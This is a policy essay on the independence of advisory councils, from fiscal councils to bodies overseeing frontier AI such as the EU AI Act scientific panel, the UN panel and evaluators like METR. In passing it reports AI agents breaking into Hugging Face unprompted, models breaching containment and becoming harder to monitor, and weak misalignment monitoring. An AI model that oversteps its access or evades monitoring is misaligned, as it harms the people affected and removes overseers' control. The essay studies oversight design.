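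It is too early to know how well the EU rule works. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to put the directive into national law, and the European Commission's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) says that checks on whether they did so have begun. Two related EU regulations also give the councils a role, but it becomes compulsory only in 2032. In April 2026 the European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) reported mixed results across member states. The Board relied on a survey of the fiscal councils, which are likely to notice when a ministry ignores them but also have an interest in stronger powers.

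### Does distance cost a council influence?

Much of the advice in the previous sections would be self-defeating if governments ignore councils that are independent of ministries. The Climate Change Committee is a useful test because it is about as independent as a British advisory council gets. It was set up by statute, and ministers cannot direct what its advice says.

The Committee has had at least one large success. It recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2038 to 2042, the government proposed the same limit, and Parliament voted it into law in June 2026, as the Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) reports. But a limit that starts in 2038 is easy for ministers to accept, because they will have left office by then. The Committee has had less success with advice that costs money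 now. Making electricity cheaper has been its top recommendation for several years, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026), but in 2026 the Committee still found insufficient progress.

The devolved governments are a better comparison because the same Committee, with the same staff and legal protection, advises all of them. It found good or moderate progress on 12 of 16 recommendations in Wales (75%), 10 of 18 in Scotland (56%) and 4 of 18 in Northern Ireland (22%). The Committee's formal independence cannot easily explain these differences. Some governments may have received harder recommendations, but that also suggests that the politics and cost of the advice are the main influence on whether governments act on it.

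Cost does not fully explain how governments respond to advice. Confirming that hydrogen will play no role in home heating would cost the UK government almost nothing, but it has only promised to consult on the question.

Distance from ministers may still reduce a council's influence. A closer council might have persuaded ministers to do more about electricity prices, though no such council exists for comparison. But closeness does not guarantee influence. In the case studies by Feinstein and Hemel, the committee that lost to career staff over the detention of immigrant families had the support of Barack Obama's appointees. The two that succeeded advised on women in the armed services, under Bill Clinton, and on childhood lead poisoning, under George W. Bush.

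Four cases chosen for close study cannot show how often committees succeed. In the two successes, the appointees got what they already wanted, so the committees may have changed what the agencies did without changing any appointee's mind.

The same article mentions committees' part in decisions on drinking water and veterans' illnesses. A drinking water council played a role in the 2001 decision to cut the permitted level of arsenic from 50 parts per billion to 10. Such examples show that advisers can matter a great deal, but people are more likely to remember advice if governments followed it.

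### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

Suppose the Coastal Defence Council drafts 20 recommendations. Its seconded staff learn that the water ministry will never accept eight of them, and the members drop those eight to avoid a pointless quarrel. The ministry accepts 11 of the remaining 12, a rate of 92%, and the council describes this as a success in its annual report.

If the council had published all 20, the ministry might have accepted the same 11 and, after an awkward debate in parliament, two of the eight that went unpublished. The council's acceptance rate would have fallen to 65%, but it would have changed more policy.

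Some of the 11 accepted recommendations may not reflect the council's influence. If the ministry had already planned seven of them, the council persuaded it to adopt at most four. Discussions in Japan's deliberation councils often followed a ministry script, so those councils could presumably have reported very high acceptance rates. A low rate doesn't prove independence, because a ministry may also reject advice that is late or badly argued.

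To tell whether a council persuaded the ministry or recommended what it already planned, a reviewer can list what the ministry had announced before the council started work and set aside every matching recommendation. The reviewer can then use the drafts to see what the council removed and why. Dropping a proposal because an official showed that it would not work is a normal part of giving good advice, but dropping it to avoid annoying the minister is not. It is easier to tell which reason applied if the council publishes its discarded options with a sentence of explanation.

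This test misses the influence a report has before it is published. A ministry that knows a critical report is due every June may quietly abandon a poor plan in May, and that decision will not appear in any list of recommendations.

The clearest evidence that advice changed a decision is a government giving up something it wanted. By November 2026, British ministers were reported to be planning to cut the 2030 target for electric cars from 80% to around 60%. If they keep it at 80% after Topping's letter, that will be better evidence of the Committee's influence than any acceptance rate, although campaigners such as Greenpeace, who argued for the same thing, would share the credit.

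## The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI

The European Union has a statutory advisory council on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the 60 members of this scientific panel serve two-year terms and advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026. Unlike most advisory councils, the panel can formally warn a regulator about one company's product.

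The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and classes the most capable of these models as carrying systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that make models in this class must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

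The AI Office enforces these rules. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate companies, order changes and impose fines.

The Commission acts as the panel's sponsoring ministry, and it has its own interests in AI. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024) lists both supervising AI models and speeding up the use of AI for economic growth among the AI Office's tasks. Japan's industry ministry combined similar roles in nuclear power before Fukushima. The Commission also needs to maintain good relations with Washington. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing"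 American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. An alert about an American model could therefore reach the Commission when acting on it would further strain those relations.

### What the Act guarantees

The EU's scientific panel has legal protections and powers that Britain's AI Council lacked. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, so the Commission cannot lawfully abolish it unless the EU's legislators change the Act. The same article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, requires members to "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their panel work. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office an alert, and Article 91 lets it ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

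The European Commission wrote most of the practical rules for the panel, which may need to tell the Commission that it is failing to act. These rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which the Commission adopted with the approval of a committee of national representatives and could amend in the same way. The regulation sets the length of members' terms, the number of votes needed for an alert and the time the AI Office has to deal with one, and determines who runs the secretariat.

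### Choosing and dismissing members

The Commission chose the members after an open call that closed in September 2025. Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci* cites a Czech university with two successful candidates as saying that more than 1,000 people applied. No academy or parliament appoints members. The Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents national governments, on how many members to appoint but not on whom to choose.

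Quotas slightly limit whom the European Commission can choose. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU and three other countries) should have between one and three members if suitable candidates apply, and at least four fifths of the panel must come from these countries. On the Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members do. With more than 1,000 applicants, the Commission could have met the quotas with many different panels, including one much less likely to challenge it. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

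The two-year terms are a bigger weakness. The Commission can renew them as often as it likes, so members nearing the end of a term may hesitate to support an alert it would not welcome. The Commission appointed all 60 members together, so their terms should all end in mid-2028, when it could replace the entire panel.

Panel members have better protection against dismissal than the American vaccine advisers had. Under the regulation, the Commission may end the membership of anyone who resigns, breaks the rules on independence from AI companies, fails to declare their interests or reveals confidential information. Members' opinions are not a ground for removal. But the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". A member dismissed on that ground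 could argue that a call for applications cannot add to those in the regulation. However, the Commission doesn't need anyone else to confirm that a ground applies, and the regulation doesn't require a hearing. The Commission then picks a replacement, normally from a reserve list it compiled itself.

The panel has more say over its chair. Members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The Commission does not have to accept the recommendation, but the members' choices, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, were both in post by November 2026.

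### Secretariat, rules and pay

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, so all of the support staff work for the institution the panel advises. They manage members' conflicts of interest, check that members carry out requested tasks and publish the panel's documents.

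The regulation gives experts a larger role in the writing than many national councils do. For each task, the Commission may appoint a member to lead the work as rapporteur, along with two contributors. If these three write the text themselves, officials will have less influence over it than the secretaries of Norwegian commissions do.

But the Commission picks the three experts and only has to consult the chair. On a sensitive question, it could choose the three most cautious of 60 experts without breaking any rule. Under the regulation's preamble, the chair "should appoint" the rapporteur and contributors together with the secretariat, but the binding article leaves the decision to the Commission.

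The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement, so even all 60 members together could not adopt a rule it opposed. The rules cover how members vote, including by "silence procedure", which usually means that a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. They can also add steps to the procedure for issuing an alert, so the secretariat has a veto over the rules for criticising its own employer.

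Members may start work on an alert or another task on their own initiative, but the European Commission pays them only if they are rapporteurs or contributors on a task the AI Office has requested. If an alert that they start themselves takes its lead author 15 days and two colleagues 10 days each, the three do 35 days of unpaid work between them. A tenured professor might manage that, but it would be harder for someone at a small research charity whose salary depends on grants.

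The limit exists because members who could pay themselves to study any subject they chose might take on too many projects. A fixed yearly allowance of, say, 100 paid days for the panel's own projects would address that risk, and the panel could divide up the days itself.

### Serving officials and seconded staff

Members may not work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose AI models if this could affect their independence. Neither the regulation nor the call contains a similar ban on employees of national governments or the Commission. A serving official, even one who works on AI policy, could therefore join in a personal capacity. The Dutch framework act would not allow this for an official who works on the council's subject.

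The European Commission reports that most members work in academia and others work in civil society, independent research and organisations linked to the public sector. The last category could include government employees, though not necessarily anyone from a ministry.

The declaration form in the European Commission's call mainly covers business interests. Applicants must list jobs from the past five years with a "legal entity", defined as a commercial enterprise or an organisation with substantial commercial funding. That definition doesn't cover a paid job in a ministry. A senior official would probably have to declare the job under a later question, which covers people who took part in the decisions of a governmental body with an interest in the panel's work. Applicants must also declare research support from such bodies, which should reveal large Commission grants. The published CVs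 will include some of the information the form misses.

Panel member Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is also Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office, where he will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). Under the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser leads the scientific approach to these models in all of the office's work. News reports had mentioned his appointment by early August 2026, and the European Commission still listed him as a panel member when it last updated its list on 5 November.

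The list may be out of date, or Abate may have stopped taking part in the panel. If he still does both jobs, he can vote on whether to warn an office whose scientific work he leads. He would have only one vote in 60, and a good adviser may well want the panel to be frank. But it is hard to see how someone can take instructions from the AI Office in one job and be independent of it in the other when both jobs concern the same models. A ban on working for the Commission during a member's term would have prevented anyone from holding both jobs.

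The AI Office borrows staff from national governments. Its 2024 notice offered seconded officials a role in detecting and investigating breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission accepts applications for these posts only through governments' representations in Brussels or other agreed channels, so a government can decide which names go forward. The office was still advertising such posts in December 2025. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) offered 24 months in a unit that coordinates AI innovation policy. The official would prepare material for the AI Board, on which their own government sits.

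The AI Office doesn't rely only on seconded officials. A notice from the European Commission (2026) offers one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. The number of secondees at the office is not public, nor is their role, if any, in the panel's secretariat.

Secondment probably matters less here than in a national council. The surveys of secondees in Brussels found that they mostly adopted the Commission's outlook, and the Commission is the body that might want to influence the panel's advice. A secondee would therefore pose much the same risk to the panel's independence as a permanent Commission official. National loyalties might still matter in an investigation of a company that the secondee's government regards as a national champion, since the secondee will eventually return home.

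### One alert, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 90* sets a fairly low bar for an alert. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. For example, panel members might suspect that a new model, already on sale in Europe, is much better at breaking into hospital computers than its maker has admitted. The panel's alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons.

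If public evidence is enough, the members can go straight to a vote. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, so with 60 seats filled it takes 31 votes. Not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members take part, 31 of them, or 78%, must be in favour.

The members might instead want the company's own test results first. Only an appointed rapporteur may request them, with authorisation from at least a third of the panel (20 members). This could be a problem for work the panel starts itself, because the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur but doesn't have to, and the regulation does not explain how the 20 members could proceed without one.

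The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, counted from the day the file is complete. It can ask for more details at any point before deciding.

Say the panel sends its request on 1 March. The AI Office asks a question on 12 March, the rapporteur answers on 22 March, and the office agrees on 5 April. The Commission gives the company until 26 April to reply. The panel reads the answer and votes on 10 May, and the AI Office decides what to do about the alert on 24 May. The process takes 12 weeks even though everyone meets every deadline. Hospitals are exposed to the model throughout, unless the AI Office acts on its own.

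Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company sends. Even if all three vote for the alert, it needs votes from at least 28 other members, who will not have read the confidential evidence. Those members can ask the three how worried they are, but may not learn much about why.

The AI Office can respond to the alert by demanding information, evaluating the model or requesting changes, or it can close the alert. The European Commission's regulation treats refusing information quite differently from closing an alert.

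| Decision | Requirement | Reasons | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel requests company information | Rapporteur and 20 members | Required from the panel | AI Office |
| AI Office refuses the request | Two weeks from a complete file | Required from the AI Office | Panel, and the AI Board through regular reports |
| Panel issues an alert | 31 members | Required from the panel | AI Office |
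| AI Office acts on the alert | Two weeks from a complete file | No specific rule | AI Board, before the office acts |
| AI Office closes the alert | Two weeks from a complete file | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a document, but not when it closes an alert from at least 31 experts without acting on it. The panel might argue that EU law's general duty to give reasons for legal acts applies to closed alerts too, but its case would be stronger if the regulation said so explicitly.

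The public may not hear about the alert either. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but not explicitly its alerts. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under the Act, so a court might count an alert as an opinion. Even then, the secretariat could withhold anything that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is especially broad, because it could cover a trade negotiation. Members who protested publicly could also lose their seats if they disclosed anything confidential.

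### Why the Commission keeps the last word

The Commission has a good case for deciding for itself whether to investigate. A company that faces a fine or has to withdraw a model can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, and the European Parliament can question the commissioner responsible. Nobody elected the panel, and its members have other jobs. If 31 votes automatically started an investigation, the panel would have some of a regulator's power, and companies would have much more reason to pressure its members.

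Trade secrets need protection too. A company's test results might show attackers how to get round its safeguards, and a description of its training methods could be very valuable to a rival. Sixty people with outside employers are harder to supervise than three. The ban on working for AI companies also applies only during a member's term, so a member could read one laboratory's files and join its competitor after leaving the panel. The duty of confidentiality would continue, but the former member would still know what was in the files.

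These arguments justify letting the AI Office decide and limiting who sees the files. They don't justify letting it close an alert without giving the panel a reason, which it could do in confidence. Companies would also lose nothing if the AI Office published the number of alerts it received, acted on and closed each year. It could probably publish a summary of each alert too, after a few months' delay.

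A secretariat inside the Commission also has practical advantages, because its staff know what the AI Office is about to investigate and can quickly arrange secure access to documents. But a liaison team could do this without the office controlling the panel's rules. Two or three staff hired by the chair could prepare the panel's work, while Commission officials handled meetings, payments and confidential files.

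### The panel's first six months

The panel first met by about the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That month, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. It was the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own.

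On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one on safety and security and one on training data and copyright, sent to more than 30 companies.

The panel then held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The agenda covered incidents in which companies lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel met about ten weeks after news of the Hugging Face break-in, which is fairly quick for a new committee of 60, though slow for an emergency.

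Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

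That last question matches a subject from the October meeting, so the panel may well have suggested it. But the AI Office may already have planned to ask it and put the subject on the agenda for that reason. Someone could find out by comparing the office's draft questions from before the meeting with the final ones. Either way, the office used the panel's work in a live case within weeks, sooner than many older councils can expect.

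In mid-November, the chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies, civil society and others. The full panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed its first projects, on model testing, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The AI Office told members where it wanted scientific advice and invited them to propose other topics, "for discussion with the AI Office".

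The AI Office also buys advice from contractors. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human control. Hiring contractors makes sense because they can spend months on a technical problem, while most panel members have other jobs. But it also allows the office to keep enforcing the Act if it stops consulting the panel. The panel would keep its right to issue alerts, but its members would have to prepare them without pay.

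The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention any alert. The panel may not have needed to issue one so far, since the AI Office was already questioning the companies involved in the best-known incidents. But because the regulation does not clearly require alerts to be published, outsiders cannot be sure that there have been none. The members could try to add such a requirement to their rules of procedure, if the secretariat agreed to propose it.

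## Whether advisory councils can oversee frontier AI

The EU's scientific panel can formally warn a regulator about a model, and the regulator then decides what to do. Most other councils that advise on AI cannot even do that. To oversee the companies that build frontier AI, a body needs four abilities:

- to see what is going on, through access to models, company records and reports of incidents
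- to judge it, with skilled people and enough computing power to run tests
- to tell others, by publishing its findings without anyone's permission
- to compel, by delaying or stopping a release or a training run.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar test, defining control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene in time to change the outcome. By this definition, a body that can only warn, audit or publish has no control. Telling still belongs on the list because it is the only ability many advisory councils have.

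Seeing a problem, judging it and reporting it are separate abilities, and a body can have some without the others. For example, an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw after signing a confidentiality agreement can judge how serious it is but cannot tell anyone.

### Why AI is hard for a part-time council

If a council had published a yearly report on frontier AI in March 2026, the report would have been badly out of date before the council began the next one. That March, no AI model had broken into even the small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for tests. One first did so in April, and by 1 December the institute had reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies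 keep changing their models and the software around them.

Suppose nine experts each give an AI council eight days a year, as the members of the imaginary Coastal Defence Council do. If five companies each release three important models a year, the experts have 72 days between them for 15 models. That is less than five days per model, even if they do nothing else.

The council also depends on the companies for most of its evidence, because only they know how they trained a model and what went wrong in testing. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, according to Brundage and colleagues. Access alone is not enough either. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke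 and colleagues recount.

Many of the people who can judge a frontier model work, or used to work, for a company that makes one. Governments that want someone well known and fairly independent therefore tend to ask the same few people. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and sits on both the EU's panel and Canada's new council. If all three bodies issued the same warning, a minister might count it as three independent opinions even though Bengio had contributed to each.

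### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General drew up. More than 2,600 people had applied. According to the panel's *FAQ*, it must produce a yearly assessment of the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and can publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

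Four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology firms, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Four votes out of 40 cannot decide much, though these members probably know more than most of their colleagues about how companies build models.

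Members' ties to governments have attracted less attention. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Members serve in a personal capacity, but someone who advises a government at home may hesitate to criticise its policy abroad. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

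The main dispute about the panel's independence from the UN itself concerns its secretariat. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to serve as the secretariat. Because UN bodies compete for mandates and money, governments feared that the staff would give self-serving advice. They wanted a working group of many UN bodies to help instead, and only with administration and logistics.

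That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. But the secretariat may also give "other substantive support" if the panel asks, which goes further than governments had intended. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call for a firewall between the scientists and the office, because the office has its own policy mandate. An office that works on global AI governance has some interest in a report that finds existing governance inadequate, though nobody has shown that it influenced the panel's text.

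The panel also started without rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on them and left them out of the founding resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to settle them, whereas the UN's climate and biodiversity panels have an assembly of all member states for this. Oweke calls the resolution vague, but the arrangement helps the AI panel stay independent by sparing it the line-by-line government approval that climate scientists face. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how the panel reaches a conclusion. In its first report, the panel noted that "no member endorses every point" but did not set out who disagreed about what.

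The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years over a full assessment. The *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities and noted that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel also relied heavily on developers' evidence. They found no published declarations of members' interests, and no published amounts or conditions for the money from its donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They say that this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and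 people who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, followed on 21 September. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. This seems partly unfair, since the panel's press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, though it does call the risk from agents' own goals the more serious concern.

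Members did not all speak with the same urgency. At an event that day, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, also criticised apocalyptic language, so Barral's employer may not explain her remark.

On paper, the UN panel is well placed to report what it finds. But it has little ability to investigate AI companies, because its job is to synthesise existing research and it cannot demand their records. Its expert members meet mostly online and do not test models. The panel has no power to compel anyone, and member states are unlikely to give it any.

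### Canada's national council

On 2 October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. His office promised independent advice, but also said that he would "play an active role in setting the council's agenda" (BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026)). The council will advise on safety and on Canada's AI strategy, including faster adoption, "national champions" and AI infrastructure. A recommendation to slow down a Canadian company would conflict with much of that remit.

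Carney's involvement has a practical justification. His office says he will concentrate on subjects where departments' responsibilities overlap, which a council attached to one ministry would find hard to address. No single ministry can suppress a report that the prime minister asked for. But he can leave a question off the agenda, and the council may have nobody else to take it to.

*Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists the council's 13 members. One member, Patrick Pichette, runs the federal Digital Transformation Agency, and another, Senator Thomas Pitfield, was Carney's principal secretary. The others include Bengio, the AI governance professor Gillian Hadfield, the co-founder of a venture capital firm, a former bank chief and a former national security adviser.

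Some of the scientists also depend on public money. BetaKit, the news site that published the list, has reported that Canada and Germany are backing LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. It also reported that Mila, whose chief executive is on the council, was negotiating new federal funding. Bengio has warned about AI's dangers so often that he is unlikely to stay silent, but a less famous scientist with the same funding might be more careful about what they say.

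Nichols does not mention a secretariat. If the prime minister's office supplies one, he could influence the drafting as well as the agenda. The list of tasks also omits access to companies' models and a right to publish without permission. Based on what the government has announced, the council can judge some questions about AI, but none of the other three abilities is secure.

### A technical institute inside a ministry

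The UK AI Security Institute is part of the department that closed Britain's two AI advisory bodies. It grew out of a taskforce the government announced in April 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes it and its early American and Japanese counterparts as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. By then the British institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had about a dozen staff.

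The money lets the institute judge AI models better than any part-time council could. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

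The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do if their safeguards fail, but not what a criminal could do with the public version against an alert company.

The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that such institutes' close relations with companies might affect their impartiality. In this case the institute's result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. A harder test of its independence would be a result that contradicted a company's claims just before a launch that ministers wanted to celebrate. The institute's staff are also civil servants, so publishing against a minister's wishes could harm them more than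 it would harm a professor.

A council could be most useful in helping the institute that tests frontier AI inform the public about its results. Parliament could give a few council members the right to read every test result, including unpublished ones, and to say publicly whether the institute's published account is fair. They could do this without revealing how an attack works.

Members might also propose tests, but this would give them less independence than it seems to. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Across the cases, groups that designed tests without controlling the computing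 power, data, funding and model access had partial independence at most. A council that sent its proposed tests to the institute would be in a similar position, so it would need some money to have an important test repeated elsewhere.

### Outside evaluators

Private and non-profit evaluators can work inside a company without answering to a minister. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

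Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A council reading only the public version would have had too much confidence in that monitoring, however expert or independent its members were.

METR was able to publish an unflattering conclusion, which counts in favour of this model, but the company had to agree to let it in. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also want an urgent search for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, that would gain business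 if auditing spread, but their proposed reforms would also restrict those evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it unfavourably with bank supervision, which Amodei had cited as a model. A bank does not choose whether to keep paying its supervisor. The supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would have no power to give the company orders.

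A council could improve this arrangement without testing anything itself. It could choose the evaluator and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, so that no company could drop an evaluator for being too strict. It could also publish a description of anything a company refused to show. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. That body would no longer be purely advisory, though it would have power over auditors, not AI companies.

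### Direct executive control

Of all these arrangements, only direct government control has taken a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

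The best argument for this approach is speed. A government that learns of a dangerous model may not be able to wait for 40 experts in different time zones to agree on a text. Elected leaders also have a better claim than an expert panel to decide whether a country should do without a product.

But Tucker and colleagues point out that the executive imposed and lifted the suspension at its own discretion, with no statutory process. A government could use the same power to punish a company that had criticised it, or spare one that had pleased it, and outsiders would struggle to tell. In September, President Trump also had several AI executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A company therefore cannot easily predict whether the government will leave it alone or shut its product down.

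A council could add a public judgement of the government's reasons for suspending an AI model. The law could let the government suspend a model at once, but require it to give the evidence to a statutory council within three days and publish the council's opinion within ten. The government could keep the suspension in place against the council's advice, but it would have to explain why, which would be uncomfortable if the evidence were weak. The president's existing science council would be a poor choice for this role because most of its first members ran technology companies.

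The same procedure should work in the other direction, so that the council could send its reasons to Congress if it thought a model was dangerous and the government did nothing.

### An independent judging body

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a new body of five to seven people that would judge companies' answers to three questions. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

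To pass, an answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never used or tested one can still pass if it says so. "Our safety committee reviews every launch" would fail because it names nobody and gives no figures. The body would publish each answer with its own reasons and the company's reply, and list the companies that had not answered.

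This scheme could start quickly because it needs no law and no access to secrets. It would also make vague promises harder to pass off as oversight. But a company could answer every question truthfully and still release a dangerous model, because the body would rely only on what companies told it and would not inspect their models.

Several of the proposed rules would suit an ordinary advisory council too. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No company or fund under review would have a seat. Companies and investors would pay a levy, with no contributor providing more than 20% of the money. The body would therefore need at least five contributors, and more than five to stay within the limit if one left. It would also need two years of funding in place before publishing its first judgement. The term sheet does not specify who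 appoints the members, and a government or an industry that wanted influence would usually start with appointments.

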